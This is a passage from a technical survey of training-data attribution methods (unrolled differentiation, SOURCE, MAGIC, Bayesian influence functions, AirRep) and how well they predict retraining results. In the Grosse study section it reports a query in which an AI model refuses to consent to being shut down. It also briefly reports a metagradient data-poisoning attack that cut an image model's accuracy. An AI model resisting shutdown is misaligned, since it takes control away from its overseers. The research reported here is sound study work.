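$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\left[\nabla R(\theta_k) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_k)\right]$$

Let $d_k$ be the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$d_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\, d_k - \eta \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

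where $H_k$ is the Hessian at step $k$. Every step adds a new push from $z$ and multiplies the accumulated effect by $I - \eta H_k$. In directions of high curvature, this factor soon wipes out the effect of earlier steps. In flat directions the effect survives to the end of training.

This procedure, unrolled differentiation, does not require the model to be at a minimum. If the Hessian and the gradient stayed constant, the pushes would form the same geometric series that LiSSA sums, and $d_k$ would approach $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Unrolling therefore gives the ordinary influence function after long training around a single minimum.

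Differentiating through a whole training run is difficult because of the storage it needs. Computing the derivative efficiently means working backwards from the last training step, which requires the parameters at every step. As of 2024, no one had done this exactly for a network with more than about 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid most of the storage with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps with average step size $\eta$, the geometric series has a closed form. Along a direction of curvature $h$, SOURCE multiplies the example's gradient by

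$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h}$$

where the influence function would multiply it by $1/h$. Each later segment then shrinks the result by a factor $e^{-\eta K h}$, with that segment's own values.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, the multiplier at a curvature of 1 is almost exactly 1, which is the exact inverse. At a curvature of 0.001 it is about 10, while the exact inverse is 1,000. SOURCE accounts for the fact that a hundred steps are too few to move the parameters far in such a flat direction.

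A damped inverse with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, gives similar multipliers, 0.91 and 9.9. SOURCE with one segment is therefore approximately a damped influence function, and the length of training sets the damping, which researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

In their experiments, Bae and colleagues used three segments and six saved checkpoints, and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, while a variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much. They tested networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters on regression, image and text tasks.

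With a single trained model, SOURCE predicted the outputs of retrained models better than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence did. With each method's scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE still had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. All the methods did much worse when only one training example was removed, probably because the noise from retraining is much larger than the effect of one example.

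A second test is closer to how someone would use an explanation. For 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, the researchers removed the training examples scored as most helpful and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods, on CIFAR-10 as well.

SOURCE's advantage was larger where the assumptions of influence functions clearly fail. In one experiment, networks trained for only three epochs on data with 30% corrupted labels or targets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, which ignores curvature, and SOURCE did best. When training had two stages with different data, SOURCE also did well at estimating how the first stage affected the final model, whereas influence functions cannot separate the stages.

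### REPLAY and the backward recursion

SOURCE approximates the unrolled derivative. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, showed how to compute it exactly for large models. They treat training as a chain of updates

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

The state $s_t$ contains the parameters and anything else the optimiser stores, such as running averages of past gradients. The vector $w$ has one weight per training example, all equal to 1 in ordinary training. The query's loss, $\phi(s_T)$, is a function $f(w)$ of these weights, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is called a metagradient. MAGIC, the attribution method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses this gradient as its scores.

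The computation starts with $\Delta_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$, the sensitivity of the query's loss to the final state. It then goes backwards through the steps, computing two quantities at each:

$$\beta_t = \nabla_w\left[h_t(s_t, w)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}\right], \qquad \Delta_t = \nabla_{s_t}\left[h_t(s_t, w)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the effect of the weights through step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ carries the sensitivity back to the previous state. Summing $\beta_t$ over all steps gives every training example's score for this query.

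The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 can illustrate the recursion. Start the parameter at 0 and take three steps of size 0.5 on the average loss, which gives 2, 3 and 3.5. Let the output be the parameter itself, so $\Delta_3 = 1$. Each step halves the effect of the previous state, so $\Delta_2 = 0.5$ and $\Delta_1 = 0.25$. The direct pushes from the 10 in the three steps are 1.25, 1 and 0.875. Its score is therefore

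$$0.25 \times 1.25 + 0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.875 = 1.69$$

and the predicted effect of setting its weight to zero is $-1.69$. Running the three steps without the 10 ends at 1.51, a change of $-1.99$. The derivative is exact, so the whole error comes from using a straight line to predict the removal of a quarter of the data.

The recursion needs the states in reverse order. Saving all of them takes too much space for a large network, so the algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of training. It splits the run into $k$ segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment in the same way, beginning with the last. This requires storing about $k\log_k T$ states and takes about as much computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. Rerunning a segment must give exactly the same states, so the data order, image augmentation and all other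 randomness have to be fixed.

The CIFAR-10 network in the MAGIC experiments trained for 600 steps. With $k = 25$, REPLAY would store about 50 states and take the equivalent of about three training runs. Lowering $k$ to 2 would reduce storage to about 18 states but increase the computation to about ten runs. Ilyas and Engstrom say that in practice it takes the equivalent of three to five training runs.

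### The smoothness condition

Even an exact derivative can be useless for predicting the effect of removing an image from the training set. The prediction assumes that the query's loss changes roughly in proportion to the image's weight, so if a slight increase in weight raises the loss by 0.01, doubling the increase should raise it by about 0.02. When the loss changes erratically instead, the derivative at one point is a poor guide to the effect of removal.

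Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training recipes often gave infinite or unhelpful metagradients. To measure the problem, they trained three times, with the weights changed by zero, one and two small steps in some direction, and compared the slope over the first step with the slope over the second. If the slopes are similar, training is "metasmooth" in that direction.

A training recipe may need changes to make it smooth. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so a parameter with very small gradients can make the metagradient extremely large. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this. Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the rest, but the scores then leave out the effects of the data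 in those early steps.

This condition is a serious restriction for anyone who wants to explain an existing model. MAGIC needs the training data, the code, the data order and a training recipe that was already smooth. If the recipe was not smooth, the model's owner would have to train a different network, and the scores would explain that network instead.

### Results with the seed fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, removed random sets of 1% of the images, and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. Across 50 test images, the average Spearman correlation between the losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, and the actual losses was 0.96. Of the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC influence, the better one reached 0.25. They also removed 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. MAGIC's correlation there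 was 0.97, while the baselines did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size without rescaling.

These scores are not comparable with TRAK's earlier 0.271 on CIFAR-10, which came from a harder test that removed half the images and averaged over several seeds. The comparison with TRAK's 0.25 is fairer because both methods were tested the same way, but it still favours MAGIC, since TRAK is designed to predict an average over training runs.

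MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20%. This is expected of a linear approximation, and they argue that MAGIC is close to the best any linear predictor can do near the full dataset.

The smallest removal they tested was 1%, or 500 images, so the result is not a direct test of single images, but it is still good evidence about them. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of removing individual examples add up, the Pearson correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the examples' estimated and true scores. A method could not then reach 0.96 if most of its scores for the images that matter were wrong.

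Data poisoning provides another check. When Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to poison the CIFAR-10 training data, the resulting network's test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it only to 91%.

But even an exact derivative can fail to predict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model with two parameters $a$ and $b$, training with any positive weight on $z$ leads to the same minimum, so the derivative with respect to that weight approaches zero as training gets longer, even though removing $z$ changes the output. Networks that train until they fit every example could have the same problem with rare images. The CIFAR-10 network trained for only 12 epochs, which may have reduced this problem.

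### The cost on ImageNet

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query. For one query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. At three to five training runs per query, scoring all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MAGIC would take the equivalent of 150,000 to 250,000 training runs.

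Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50s took about 400 GPU-hours each to train. At that rate, one query would take 1,200 to 2,000 GPU-hours, and querying the whole validation set would take 60 to 100 million GPU-hours.

Park and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained in 17.5 minutes on one A100. At three to five times the training time, one query would take between 50 and 90 minutes, and the whole validation set would take five to eight years on one GPU. A smaller test that scores 50 queries and retrains on 100 subsets would take three to four days on one GPU, if that ratio holds and the training recipe can be made smooth.

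Memory does not seem to be the obstacle to differentiating through the whole training run. A ResNet-50 that trains for 100 epochs in batches of 1,000 images takes about 128,000 steps. Each state, including momentum, occupies about 200 megabytes, so storing them all would require 26 terabytes. With $k = 51$, REPLAY would store about 153 states, or 31 gigabytes, and use about as much compute as four training runs.

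### Sharing a run between queries

Chen and colleagues try to share computation across many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one REPLAY run can start from a weighted sum of the queries' gradients and produce the same weighted sum of their scores. They then try to recover the scores for $k$ queries from fewer than $k$ such sums.

They estimate each query's scores by projecting them onto the sums measured so far, which takes one extra forward pass through training for each backward pass. Of their two algorithms, MAGE chooses the sums that capture the most of the total squared size of all the scores, while SPELL chooses sums in a way that gives each query equal importance, regardless of the size of its scores.

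They tested both on 500 queries, for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the LDS with 1% of the training data removed and the seed fixed. A "replay" is one backward pass through training.

| Data | Replays | MAGE | SPELL | Random sums | One query per replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
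| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (MAGIC) | – | – | – | 0.91 |
| TinyStories | 50 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| TinyStories | 100 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| TinyStories | 500 (MAGIC) | – | – | – | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's accuracy with a fifth of the replays. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't make the method practical for ImageNet, where a fifth of the queries would still require 10,000 replays, equivalent to 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, plus the forward passes.

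MAGE is more accurate than it looks. On CIFAR-10 with 100 replays, its error in reconstructing the full table of scores was only 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL. Score sizes differ enormously between queries. In a test with 1,000 queries, a quarter of them held 99% of the total squared size. With 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on that quarter, as high as MAGIC's, but only 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest scores. SPELL's LDS was 0.76 and 0.59 on the same two quarters.

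Queries with large scores are almost exactly those with large gradients. Under the usual classification loss, these tend to be images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, which are also the images people most want explained. MAGE may therefore be the better choice for investigating errors, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### The wrong optimiser and accumulated error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the sources of error in methods that follow training step by step. It compares their estimates with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from one step of the original run.

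One large error came from formulas that assumed plain gradient descent, when most current models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. With AdamW, an example's gradient also changes the optimiser's running averages, which affect later steps. The researchers derived a formula that includes these changes. The table gives the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

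| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
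| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered as much. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation at each step. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step, and the errors accumulate more when more training steps remain. On MNIST, the estimates for examples used near the end of training were nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested.

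The formula is most accurate when the network has hardly learned anything, so the high correlations at low learning rates are less impressive than they look. The MNIST networks trained for only 78 steps, and AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the parameters therefore moved by less than about 0.001 in total.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, these estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so users could use them to identify which scores to distrust.

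Their analysis left out MAGIC, which differentiates the actual updates and so avoids errors from assuming the wrong optimiser, but still uses a linear approximation. Chen and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. On TinyStories, where fine-tuning took 256 steps at a very low learning rate, MAGIC scored above 0.99 whether they removed 1% or 5% of the data. On CIFAR-10, where the network trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, the score fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

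### When the training recipe breaks the method

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested MAGIC on longer runs in *MathaMAGICal* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then asked which blocks of training text affected the loss on held-out arithmetic problems.

For a model with 86 million parameters, going backwards through all 30,518 training steps failed. The sensitivity $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, it takes about 17,500 steps to grow by a factor of $10^{38}$, which is close to the largest number that single precision can hold. So 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of $\Delta_t$ made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

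Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training from saved checkpoints and attributed only the new steps, retraining without 1% of the new data each time.

| Model | Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 86 million parameters | 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86 million parameters | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
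| 86 million parameters | 400 | 256 | -0.08 |
| 152 million parameters | 100 | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |

Batch size also seemed to matter, since windows with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. But smaller batches also meant more steps, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Following the training steps clearly helped in the short windows. On six of them, MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99, while gradient dot products from a single checkpoint scored between -0.08 and 0.21. SOURCE exceeded the researchers' 24-hour limit before producing any scores.

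The constant under AdamW's square root had a narrow useful range. With a value of zero, the scores were not finite even in a short window. A value of $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. At $10^{-4}$, the model solved none of 200 arithmetic test problems after a full training run, compared with 189 for the ordinary recipe. No tested value gave both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

MAGIC worked on CIFAR-10 over 600 and 2,000 steps, so it does not always fail after a few hundred steps. The number of steps it can handle seems to depend on the optimiser, batch size, learning rate and architecture. Anyone who uses it on a new training recipe therefore needs to retrain some models to check its accuracy.

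Lee and colleagues also compared scores between runs that used the same blocks but different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rankings of individual blocks had correlations of at most 0.09, so a block that helped in one run could easily be harmful in another. Broader patterns did repeat, such as the large effects, both helpful and harmful, of worked arithmetic examples. Accurate scores for one model may therefore explain why that model made a mistake without showing which individual examples would matter in another training run.

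### No test on ImageNet yet

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on the full ImageNet training set. The image experiments with SOURCE used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PACS, a set of photographs and drawings. Ilyas and Engstrom used CIFAR-10 for images, as did Chen and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues used MNIST.

The length of training may be a bigger obstacle than the number of images. Even the short 15-epoch recipe for training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet would take about 19,000 steps with batches of 1,000. That is nearly ten times as many steps as the longest CIFAR-10 run on which MAGIC has worked. A test would have to show whether a network can train that long, reach normal accuracy and remain smooth enough for the derivative to predict anything.

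## How do the estimates fare in language models with billions of parameters?

Researchers have computed influence estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as a ResNet-50. Retraining such a model even once takes a huge amount of compute, so they have judged the estimates by comparing them with the PBRF on smaller models or by reading the highest-scoring texts. They have tested estimates against retraining only for small models and for fine-tuning, in which a trained model is trained a little longer on a small dataset.

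### Scoring text for a 52-billion-parameter model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion. In one example, the prompt was a request that an AI assistant consent to being shut down, and the completion was the assistant's refusal. A training sequence's score estimates how much one more copy of it would raise the completion's log-probability. The scores covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between words.

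EK-FAC still requires the training gradients. Computing them for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining the model, so Grosse and colleagues scored only part of the corpus, which they chose in two ways.

One way to narrow down the training data was a keyword search called TF-IDF, which favours texts that share rare words with the query. The search kept the top 10,000 sequences for each query. This saves a lot of computation, but it misses any influential text that shares few words with the query.

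The other method was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and use each training gradient for many queries at once. The researchers estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the keyword search had found. Their scans were larger than that but still covered only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some texts with higher scores.

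### A check on the smallest model

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's estimates by comparing them with the PBRF, not by retraining any of the four models. They started with small networks trained on tabular data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 500 random training examples for each query. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. The results were similar for five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, though the researchers could only approximate the PBRF for that model.

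This is good evidence that EK-FAC is an adequate solver for the smaller models, but it does not show how well the estimates match retraining. Grosse and colleagues say that they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training effects they want to understand. Of the four language models, they also checked only the smallest. For the largest ones, they split each layer's matrices into blocks to save memory, a further approximation that the comparison with the PBRF did not test.

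### More abstract matches in larger models

The main finding is that the highest-scoring sequences become more abstractly related to the query as models grow. For the shutdown query, the 810-million-parameter model's top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was a news report about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer does not want its crew to leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

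Grosse and colleagues identified the abstract matches by reading the texts. The pattern appeared for several kinds of query, including programming, mathematics and text in other languages, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one example. But the abstract matches come from models whose scores nobody had checked, even against the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues also left out sequences whose score came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such scores were errors or real influences, so the texts they displayed may make the method look more reliable than it is.

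The scores also suggest that no short list of texts can explain most completions. In another query, the assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness. The sequence displayed for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, which means that one more copy of it would raise the completion's probability by about 13%. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose scores were plotted. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of several million sequences is tens of thousands of texts.

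Training sequences had almost no estimated influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. This result would be fairly easy to test by fine-tuning a model on the same facts in each order and checking whether only one order helps.

All the scores describe pretrained models. Many of the completions came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so the scores may not explain why that assistant produced them.

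### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (presented at ICLR 2026) replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. Instead of one set of trained parameters $\theta^*$, the method considers a whole distribution of parameters near it:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right)$$

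Parameters with a low training loss are more likely, and the second term keeps them close to $\theta^*$. Each weight $w_i$ is normally 1. Differentiating the query's average loss with respect to the weight of example $z_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\mathbb{E}[L(q,\theta)] = -\text{Cov}\left(L(z_i,\theta),\, L(q,\theta)\right)$$

If the losses on $z_i$ and $q$ tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving $z_i$ more weight should lower the loss on $q$.

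The earlier example with training examples A and B, where the two curvatures were 1 and 0.01, shows how this relates to the inverse Hessian. With no extra penalty, the sampled parameters have variances of 1 and 100, because they can move further in the flatter direction. If the losses are linear in the parameters, the covariances of A's and B's losses with the query's loss are 3 and 100, the same scores the exact inverse gave. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.01 changes them to 2.97 and 50, as damping did. When the losses curve, the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the influence function leaves out.

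To draw the samples, the method takes noisy gradient steps from the trained parameters, with a constant pull back towards them. At each sample it computes the loss on every training example and query, which needs only forward passes. The estimate can still be wrong if there are too few samples or the noisy steps explore the distribution poorly. The user also has to choose $\gamma$ and the amount of noise.

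### How accurate is the Bayesian version?

When the researchers retrained models on subsets of CIFAR-10, its LDS was close to EK-FAC's, slightly higher on small subsets and slightly lower on large ones. Both methods beat gradient dot products and single-model TRAK.

These results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how accurate each one is. The scores varied widely across five repeats with different seeds, and the researchers write that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions may not capture the real effects of individual examples. They trained the network they scored for eight epochs but the retrained networks for only one, so the test did not repeat the training it was meant to explain. Their formula for the LDS also ranks the queries within each subset, while Park and colleagues ranked the subsets for each query. If the experiments followed the researchers'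 formula, a method could raise its score by distinguishing hard queries from easy ones.

In the only retraining test on a language model, researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The Bayesian method had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient dot products. Its score was the best from a wide search over settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, although the researchers expect better samplers to close it.

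For larger models and datasets, they judged the results by inspection. In Pythia-2.8B, the method linked words to their translations and numerals to their spellings. For an Inception network on ImageNet, its top training image matched EK-FAC's for three of the four queries shown. But their estimates differed on whether pictures of oranges helped or harmed the classification of a lemon. Retraining without the oranges could show which estimate was right.

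The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models, in a test with 18 queries and 400 training sequences. EK-FAC takes a long time to set up, so more queries would narrow the gap. So far, there is no evidence that the Bayesian method is more accurate on large language models, so the reason to use it there is its speed.

### Retraining tests with fine-tuned models

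Fine-tuning takes so much less compute than pretraining that researchers can repeat it many times, as Ilyas and Engstrom did to test MAGIC on Gemma-2B. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested less compute-intensive methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100 random subsets of each dataset.

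The table gives the LDS for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with LoGRA as the influence function. The text embedding is a general-purpose model that scores texts by similarity of meaning. Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, starts from that embedding and trains it to predict the results of earlier fine-tuning runs.

| Method | FLAN (language tasks) | Alpaca (instructions) | Tulu (mixed instructions) | SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe answers) |
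|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| TracIn | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| Text embedding | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

LoGRA's scores are in the same range as TRAK's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so influence estimates do not seem to be much more accurate for language models than for image classifiers. Seed noise is a less convincing explanation for the imperfect scores here, because Vary and colleagues found that it limits the score much less for fine-tuned language models than for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

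AirRep did best on all four datasets, mostly because it weighs the examples in a group against each other and less because it scores single examples better. When Sun and colleagues removed the weighing, its average fell from 0.262 to 0.198, close to LoGRA's 0.185. Its advantage therefore matters more for predicting the effect of a whole dataset than for finding the one text behind an answer.

AirRep was trained only on fine-tuning runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, yet it did about as well as the best gradient methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some of what can be learned about training data from a small model therefore seems to hold for a model 14 times as large.

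### Can small models stand in for large ones?

If data affected small and large models in the same way, researchers could check an estimate for a large model by retraining only a small one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this by training language models from scratch on ten datasets, such as scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. On five of six test sets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters explained 89% to 99% of the variation in the losses of models with 760 million. On the sixth, SQuAD (questions about short passages), they explained 65%. Still smaller models, trained with 370 times less compute than the large ones, predicted the large models' losses poorly on SQuAD and on TriviaQA (trivia questions).

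A small model could be informative even when it performed poorly on a task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large models.

This is strong evidence that the estimates can help in choosing between sources of training data, but weaker evidence that they can measure a single document's effect on a particular answer. The agreement was less reliable for individual test questions, again especially on SQuAD, and Lee and colleagues' scores for individual blocks of text hardly carried over even from one training run to another.

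In the same study, the researchers tested individual TRAK scores on images. They computed scores from ResNets of different widths and compared them with the results of retraining the widest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. The best result in this 2025 retraining test is close to the 0.188 that Park and colleagues reported on ImageNet in 2023.

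Small networks can thus replace large ones with little loss, at least for a method that, like TRAK, is not very accurate. TRAK may detect only the broad effects that networks of all sizes share. The researchers acknowledge that a more accurate method might depend more on network size.

### Why benchmarks disagree about keyword search

Some benchmarks test whether a method can find the training documents that state a fact the model has learned. Keyword search beats gradient methods on some of these benchmarks and loses to them on others. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmarks differ in their training text, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell what causes the disagreement.

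They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts and changed one property of the data at a time. In one task, each fact was that a function with a made-up name always returns the same value. They measured each method's recall, which is the share of the $N$ documents stating a fact that appear in the method's top $N$. They used recall as a substitute for retraining, assuming that the model learned each fact from the documents that state it.

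Recall for the gradient methods fell as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, sentences that copied the wording of the queries but described other functions. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also dropped. BM25, a keyword search, did well throughout because the made-up name in each query appeared only in the right documents.

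Keyword search therefore does well when a query shares rare words with its source, while gradient methods do worse when facts are repeated or other texts imitate the query. Benchmarks that differ in these respects could easily rank the methods in opposite orders. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since keyword search nearly matched LoGRA on SafeRLHF but was far behind it on FLAN.

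However, low recall does not always mean that the influence estimates are wrong. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them should have little effect, as with the copies of a duplicated photograph. The distractors may also have had a real influence. Each ended in the same answer as one of the facts and used the query's wording, which the other documents avoided, so it could have trained the model to give that answer after that wording. A high ranking for a distractor might therefore correctly reflect the effect of removing it.

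### Examples the model has already learned

Yu and colleagues trace much of the low recall to the loss function. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, and the many irrelevant tokens around them outweigh their contribution.

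Two changes improved recall. The first was to use the log-odds gradient for the training documents, and the second was to average over only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each. On a dataset with distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01 with neither change, 0.35 with the first, 0.30 with the second and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

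They also tested the changes on an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, by removing each method's highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means the method found documents that mattered more. With the log-odds gradient, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 40% for TRAK, compared with 8% before. With both changes, the fall grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient dot products, mostly because of the log-odds gradient.

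This is the study's most useful result because it does not require deciding in advance which documents should matter. As in the example with the parameters $a$ and $b$, the ordinary gradient can miss the document from which the model learned a fact, and the log-odds gradient restores that document's score. The new score is better at finding documents whose removal makes the model forget a fact, although it is no longer the influence function of the training loss.

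### Which layers to use

Researchers who restrict the calculation to some layers have disagreed about which to keep. An earlier study recommended the first layer, which turns words into vectors. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this recommendation on four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They added errors to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples each method scored as most harmful, and retrained.

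For Mistral 7B, scores from the early and middle attention layers usually gave the most accurate retrained models. The best layers beat the worst, generally the final classification layer, by 10% to 15%. In RoBERTa-Large, a smaller model, however, one method did best with the last group of attention layers. In Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

The ranking of layers also depends on how one combines the scores. Vitel and Chhabra first averaged them, then tried giving votes to the training examples that ranked as most harmful for each layer and validation example. On Mistral 7B, voting moved TracIn with the classification layer from twelfth place to joint first, so that layer evidently contained useful information that averaging had hidden.

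This test used retraining, but it measured how well the scores help clean a dataset, not whether they explain a particular prediction. It also covered only TracIn, a cosine version of TracIn, and DataInf. Using EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was on average spread about evenly across the layers, with the most abstract matches in the middle layers. Using only the middle layers might therefore keep those matches but lose about as much influence as using any other group of the same number of layers.

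## Are the estimates useful for explaining a model in practice?

Influence estimates that poorly predict the results of retraining may still be good enough for some uses. Someone cleaning a dataset can look at each image with a suspicious score, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but someone telling a patient why a classifier misread a scan can't check the explanation this way. The most informative tests therefore resemble the intended use. In these tests, researchers remove or change the highest-scoring training examples, retrain the model, and see whether its behaviour changes.

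### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it correctly describes why the model did what it did. Influence rankings often look plausible because the top images resemble the query, but resemblance doesn't show that those images affected the model. Suppose one network is trained on a collection of photographs that includes strawberries, and another on the same collection without the strawberries. Searching the full collection for pictures that look like a strawberry query gives the same results for both networks, even though those pictures can't have affected the second one.

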